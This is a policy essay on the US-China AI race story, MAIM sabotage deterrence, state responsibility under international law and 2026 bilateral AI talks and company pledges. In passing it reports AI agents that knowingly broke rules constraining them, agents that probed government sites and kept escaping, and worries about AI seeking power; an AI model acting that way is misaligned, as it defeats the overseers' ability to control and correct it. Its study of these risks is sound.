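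Some of the evidence comes from companies' sales pitches and lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, to support proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

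According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, Hsu still found no such project in China.

Transformer also points to people who moved between the industry and government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks had invested in several AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* makes the related charge that combining economic and security goals is a "critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support.

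This evidence shows that companies spread the story and often gained from it, not that they invented it. American alarm followed the Chinese government's own 2017 AI plan, and politicians of both parties also took up the idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The companies also disagreed about which policies the race called for. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, but Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology abroad.

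The accused can also reply that they were sincere. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues think some probably believe their own story. The Biden administration's chip controls support this defence, since they cost American chipmakers sales and officials adopted them partly for fear that China might reach AGI first. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that the article says shaped Biden's policy. This gives the magazine some reason to treat those groups gently, though it reports the connection.

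A person can sincerely believe a claim and still be at fault for not checking it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an old ship and sends it to sea, where everyone aboard drowns. The owner truly believed the ship was safe, but Clifford held him guilty because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. An executive who tells Congress that China is racing has the same duty to check, particularly if he will profit when Congress believes him.

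The story may also have weakened opponents of racing in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out in 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. This is only one person's account, but it describes how talk of a race could help start one.

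### Leaving the task to the rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on rivals to stop a one-sided race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. Wang is the executive who warned Congress about China, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a commission that called for much more military spending on AI. Their plan still conflicts with an all-out race, because the leader would also have to hold back.

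The argument goes as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Its rivals would see an attempt to do this as a threat to their survival, and would rather risk a conflict than let it succeed.
3. They could sabotage the project, starting with covert action and moving on to open cyberattacks. As a last resort they could bomb data centres or power supplies.
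4. The leading state would expect this, and would rather limit its project or negotiate than lose the project or fight a war.
5. Every state capable of trying would face the same threat, so none would try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. But if their argument is right, it falls to the rival to stop a one-sided race, because the rival is able to and has a strong reason to protect itself. Yet the rival may have caused none of the danger, and it usually knows less about it than the racing state does.

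Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival may not see the work or understand how dangerous it is. Sabotage might also fail, since companies can rebuild data centres or move a training run elsewhere.

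These doubts multiply. Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous project, a 70% chance of recognising the danger, a 50% chance of being willing to attack and a 60% chance of succeeding, each assuming the previous steps. Its overall chance of stopping the project would be only about 15%. If each figure were 95%, as it might be for a well-prepared nuclear power retaliating against an attack, the overall chance would be about 81%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why deterrence needs every step to be reliable.

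A threat to attack might not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also refuse to accept MAIM by protecting and hiding its projects and threatening massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

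In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He takes the conditions for successful deterrence from earlier military research. A state must clearly communicate a red line and credibly commit to imposing consequences on anyone who crosses it. Abecassis finds that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

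A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by someone who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes making thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research a red line. The commenter thinks this would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* also defends MAIM and calls fully autonomous research the most plausible path to AI dominance. It also says that states such as Russia would never trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

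This rule is clearer, but an outsider would find it hard to apply. Even Anthropic relies on its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. A foreign intelligence agency would have to measure that share from outside and decide whether 80% or 95% counted as fully automated. It might attack an ordinary company if it set the threshold too low, or act too late if the threshold was too high.

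A second reply concerns the size of a lead. Wildeford and Delaney share Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that the leader could dominate rivals who were close behind. The commenter answers that when AI is improving very quickly, a short delay could become a large difference in power. That is possible, but such rapid progress would also leave rivals even less time to find the project and agree on a response. The same defenders suggest that states could remain able to disrupt each other by keeping large computing centres visible and unhardened, but this would require the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

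A 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American policy institute, is about the danger of preventive attack, which means striking a rival before it becomes too strong. Citing it, Rendall and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. If so, MAIM would be most likely to stop a race when the danger of war was greatest.

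An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that fear of a winner-takes-all race would make states rush instead of hold back, since each would have reason to release an unsafe system before the other could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive of deterrence, because a race could lead to war and even a temporary delay would give researchers more time. They don't expect deterrence to last, since algorithms would keep improving while the largest projects waited. They also worry that states would train AI systems to watch and defeat one another, which could encourage those systems to seek power.

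These arguments mostly leave aside the rival's motive to act, which may be weak in a one-sided race. Chinese leaders who don't pursue superintelligence because they think it impossible or far away have little reason to attack an American project to build it. The more sincere their lack of interest, the less likely they are to provide the deterrence that MAIM requires. Leaders who avoid superintelligence out of fear would be more willing to attack, but they would also have more reason to negotiate first.

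### What international law requires

International law would also forbid a rival from carrying out MAIM's last resort. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. A training run is not an armed attack, and most governments reject a right to strike first against a distant threat. A state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation, against a state that has broken international law, but these can't include force. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force.

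The racing state's own duties are less clear. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, which binds states without their signature, even though the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and breaks one of its international obligations.

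Under the articles, a company's conduct does not normally count as the state's unless the company exercises governmental powers given to it by law, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice has applied the control test strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show US control of the operations in which they occurred.

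Under that test, defence contracts and speeches about winning a race don't make OpenAI's training runs acts of the United States, though a project that government officials directed might qualify. The same rule applies to China and Tencent. Even state ownership of a company is not enough unless the state controls the conduct in question.

A state can still be responsible for failing to restrain a company. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged farmland in Washington State, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible. The ICJ took a broader view in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The judges did not establish who had laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

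These cases helped establish a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable care that activities in its territory don't seriously harm other states. A government can meet the duty and still fail to prevent the harm. The required care increases with the risk, so a government would have to do more about a nuclear reactor than about a paper mill.

In 2001, the International Law Commission also wrote articles on preventing cross-border harm, which would suit AI fairly well if governments accepted them for this purpose. They cover lawful but hazardous activities, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. They would require governments to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risks, and notify and consult the countries in danger. However, they apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences". An explosion clearly qualifies, but a lawyer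 would have to argue that damage from an escaped AI system does too.

The strongest recent support comes from climate law, where the ICJ advised in July 2025 that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The duty carries a strict standard of due diligence, which includes regulating private companies. The Court found that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the harm, and noted that scientists can estimate each state's share of emissions. No comparable method exists for dividing responsibility for an AI race. The Court was also interpreting environmental law, so its opinion supports an argument about AI only by analogy.

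An earlier judgment rejected an excuse similar to the claim that a rival would go ahead anyway. In Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ held in 2007 that a state can't escape its duty to prevent genocide by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states might have succeeded together if each had done its part. The judgment concerns a specific treaty and a crime far removed from training an AI model, but the reasoning would apply to any duty that several states share.

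| Settled law | What lawyers would still have to argue for AI |
|---|---|
| A company's conduct belongs to the state if the state directs or controls it | That a government's close ties to an AI company amount to control |
| A state must take reasonable care to prevent significant environmental harm to other states | That the same duty covers cyberattacks or loss of control of AI |
| More dangerous activities require more care | That reasonable care means independent tests, a licence or a halt |
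| Several states can each be responsible for harm they cause together | How much each racing state contributes to the danger |

A government could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite investigations from August 2026 into AI agents that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. These findings are enough that a responsible government must investigate, even though they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

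Enforcing any such duty would be difficult. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. But the UN General Assembly could, by majority vote and without their consent, ask the ICJ what governments must do about dangerous AI. It asked for the climate opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people. The answer would not be binding, but it would make it harder for any government to claim that others were responsible for stopping its companies.

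## What governments and companies have undertaken, and who can check it

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly promised the other to limit work on AGI or recursive self-improvement, or to let foreign inspectors examine that work. They had agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. American companies had promised more, but nothing that would help one government check on the other.

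### Geneva and Lima

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks. If so, China could be content with a meeting that reveals nothing about its laboratories.

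In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits of 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It also notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of this first round as modest.

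The Lima statement was probably easy to make, because neither country has an obvious reason to let software launch its nuclear weapons. Checking it would be very hard, because inspectors would need access to each country's most secret command systems. Even if China complied perfectly, Washington could not infer from that whether China was pursuing AGI, because a state could build superintelligence and still leave the nuclear decision to its president.

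### One agreement in two versions

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides' negotiators discussed AI again in September during consultations on economics and trade. A source told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that Washington feared a future Chinese model as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted to complain about Chinese distillation of American models. These worries are about what Chinese models can do, and resolving them would not establish what Beijing is aiming for.

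Xi then came to Washington, and the two governments published their results separately. The American text is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one came from the State Council. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
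|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second measure | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

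The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two texts otherwise match closely, so the governments probably did agree on what both texts say.

The American and Chinese leaders agreed on little. Their promise to exchange views does not oblige either government to disclose facts. Officials from either country could attend every session and speak at length about the danger of runaway AI without mentioning a single laboratory. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That agreement concerns how people use AI, whereas the dispute stems from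 fear of what laboratories build.

### What an incident alert could reveal

The incident channel resembles the teletype link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 for crises. The idea is sensible, but almost all its details are missing. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

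The AI safety channel between the US and China could help prevent a war without either side learning anything about the other's plans. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and this work has the same purpose.

An alert might still reveal a secret AI programme. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If Beijing warned Washington that it had lost control of agents doing AI research, Washington would learn that China had been automating AI research on a serious scale. A government hiding such a programme would therefore hesitate to send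 the alert.

Some invented numbers show how little silence on the channel would mean. Take the observer who thinks it 30% likely that a rival is secretly racing. Suppose that a racing state has a 50% chance of such an accident in any year and would report one accident in five, and that an innocent state has no such research to go wrong. The chance of a year without an alert is then 90% for a racing state and 100% for an innocent one:

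(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28

A whole year of silence lowers the estimate by about two percentage points.

### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics, as EconoTimes noted, so they were not yet a joint plan.

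Shared testing methods would be useful, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without a test that both sides accepted. But a laboratory can explain how it tests a model for skill at AI research without revealing how its own models scored. Tests before release would also miss models never meant for release, and a secret project would have no reason to release anything. Kyle Chan of Brookings has said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. This is realistic, but information that both governments willingly share will seldom help either expose the other's secret work.

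Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to an account by the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The account doesn't mention any session of the AI dialogue.

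BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is not a strong source, but NPR's report of Trump's press conference the next day supports the gist. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said there that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but announced neither their content nor a date for negotiating them.

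Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, since a general could approve a campaign and leave every choice of target to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, raises the same problem and says that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

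Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. That day, Trump and Xi joined President Vladimir Putin of Russia in a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They published no such text on military AI. By 28 November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

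None of this was meant to slow the race. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, even well-drafted and strictly enforced guardrails could leave both countries free to build superintelligence.

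### Rules for two countries or for all of them

On the day he discussed guardrails with Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle SI", The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had welcomed the dialogue in September but insisted it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The administration can accept guardrails that it writes with Beijing and still reject any that other countries help to write.

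By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, Yeni Şafak reported. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China said its aims were to help countries innovate together, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards.

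An international organisation could in principle check a government's claim, as the IAEA did in South Africa. Its members would have to declare their large data centres and give its staff the right to visit them. The aims China announced include neither requirement, and pursuing them would spread AI more widely without limiting how powerful it becomes. Xi has since offered the BRICS countries an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the same purpose. China would gain influence from leading such projects whether or not it was racing, so its enthusiasm for them is weak evidence of restraint.

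### Pledges and pauses by companies

Some companies have gone further than their governments in one respect, by agreeing to admit outside evaluators. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate on the same problem. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

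Embedded evaluators could be valuable, for instance by checking Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. But an evaluator embedded at Anthropic can't tell what a Chinese laboratory is doing, so the pledges don't help the US government judge the Chinese government. They could help China judge American companies if it trusted the evaluators. It would have little reason to trust an American organisation that Anthropic had chosen, and Anthropic would be unlikely to admit a Chinese one. Evaluators from a third country might be acceptable to both Anthropic and China.

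Amodei's other two steps depend on other people's consent, and neither has become a commitment. Employees have made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which can embarrass a company but can't bind it. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence, and he asked researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reported. He did not promise that Meta would leave it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind every American company, but she was speaking for herself and not for a majority.

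Companies have also paused some of their work. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of one kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused most training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

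These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it wants to, but they are poor signals to Beijing. Even a company racing as hard as it could would have to stop and repair a system whose agents kept escaping, so a pause sets a racing company back little more than it does any other. Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for what had stopped, and the companies decided when to start again.

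Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Whether it pauses now depends on what it believes about its rivals. OpenAI is close beside it and Chinese companies are only months behind, so the condition might never be met. The change is understandable in a company that expects less careful rivals to take its place, but it also writes the excuse that "they will do it anyway" into company policy.

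### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a rule for the whole American AI industry. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

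An external auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures. That might reduce accidents, but a company whose procedures allowed it could automate all its research and still pass every audit. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". If this gave the government regular access to the companies' results, officials would know much more about the American side of the race. Chinese officials would not have that knowledge, and no Chinese company signed the accord.

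### The undertakings side by side

| Undertaking | Who made it | What they promised | Does it bind? | Who can check it | Does it limit superintelligence or self-improvement? | Could one government use it to test the other's disinterest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Politically | Each state, for its own forces | No | No |
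| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Politically | Each can see whether the other attends | No | Only if officials volunteer facts |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | A means of communicating about AI incidents | Politically | Nobody, unless an incident becomes visible | No | Barely, since silence means little |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Humans take part in military decisions | No published text | Nobody yet | No | No |
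| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Trump | Undefined | No published text | Nobody yet | Not so far | Not so far |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, in its 2025 proposal | Shared development and common standards | The stated aims contain no limits | The stated aims include no inspectors | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Internal controls, auditors and board committees | No | Auditors and a US official | No | No |
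| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | By the companies' own word | The evaluators | No | Only Beijing could, if it trusted them |
| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | To stop some work until it is safer | By the companies' own word | Mainly the companies | For a time | No |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic | No pause without a significant lead | By the company's own word | Anthropic | Only if it is well ahead | No |

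### Responsibility accepted and responsibility left

The US government has the strongest responsibility for stopping an American race, but it has asked the companies to police themselves and has told other countries not to regulate them. The companies, which know the most, have accepted a duty to show their work to outsiders, but only to outsiders they choose. China has said repeatedly that humans must control AI, but it has done nothing to make its own restraint easier to check. The Shenzhen guardrails do not include the other countries that an escaped system would endanger.

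Distrust explains part of this. An American participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, quoted in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the talks rest on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other. Mutual interest is enough for a hotline, since neither side wants an accidental war. A limit on AI research would be much harder to agree on without inspections, because each side would lose badly if it kept the limit and the other broke it.

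With little effort, Washington could still use the dialogue to ask Beijing to state in writing whether China is trying to build AGI or AI that improves itself, what it means by those terms, and whether the answer covers Chinese companies. Washington would have to answer the same questions about the United States. A written denial would barely change anyone's estimate of whether China is seeking such AI, but it would give negotiators a definite claim to turn into limits that inspectors could check. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
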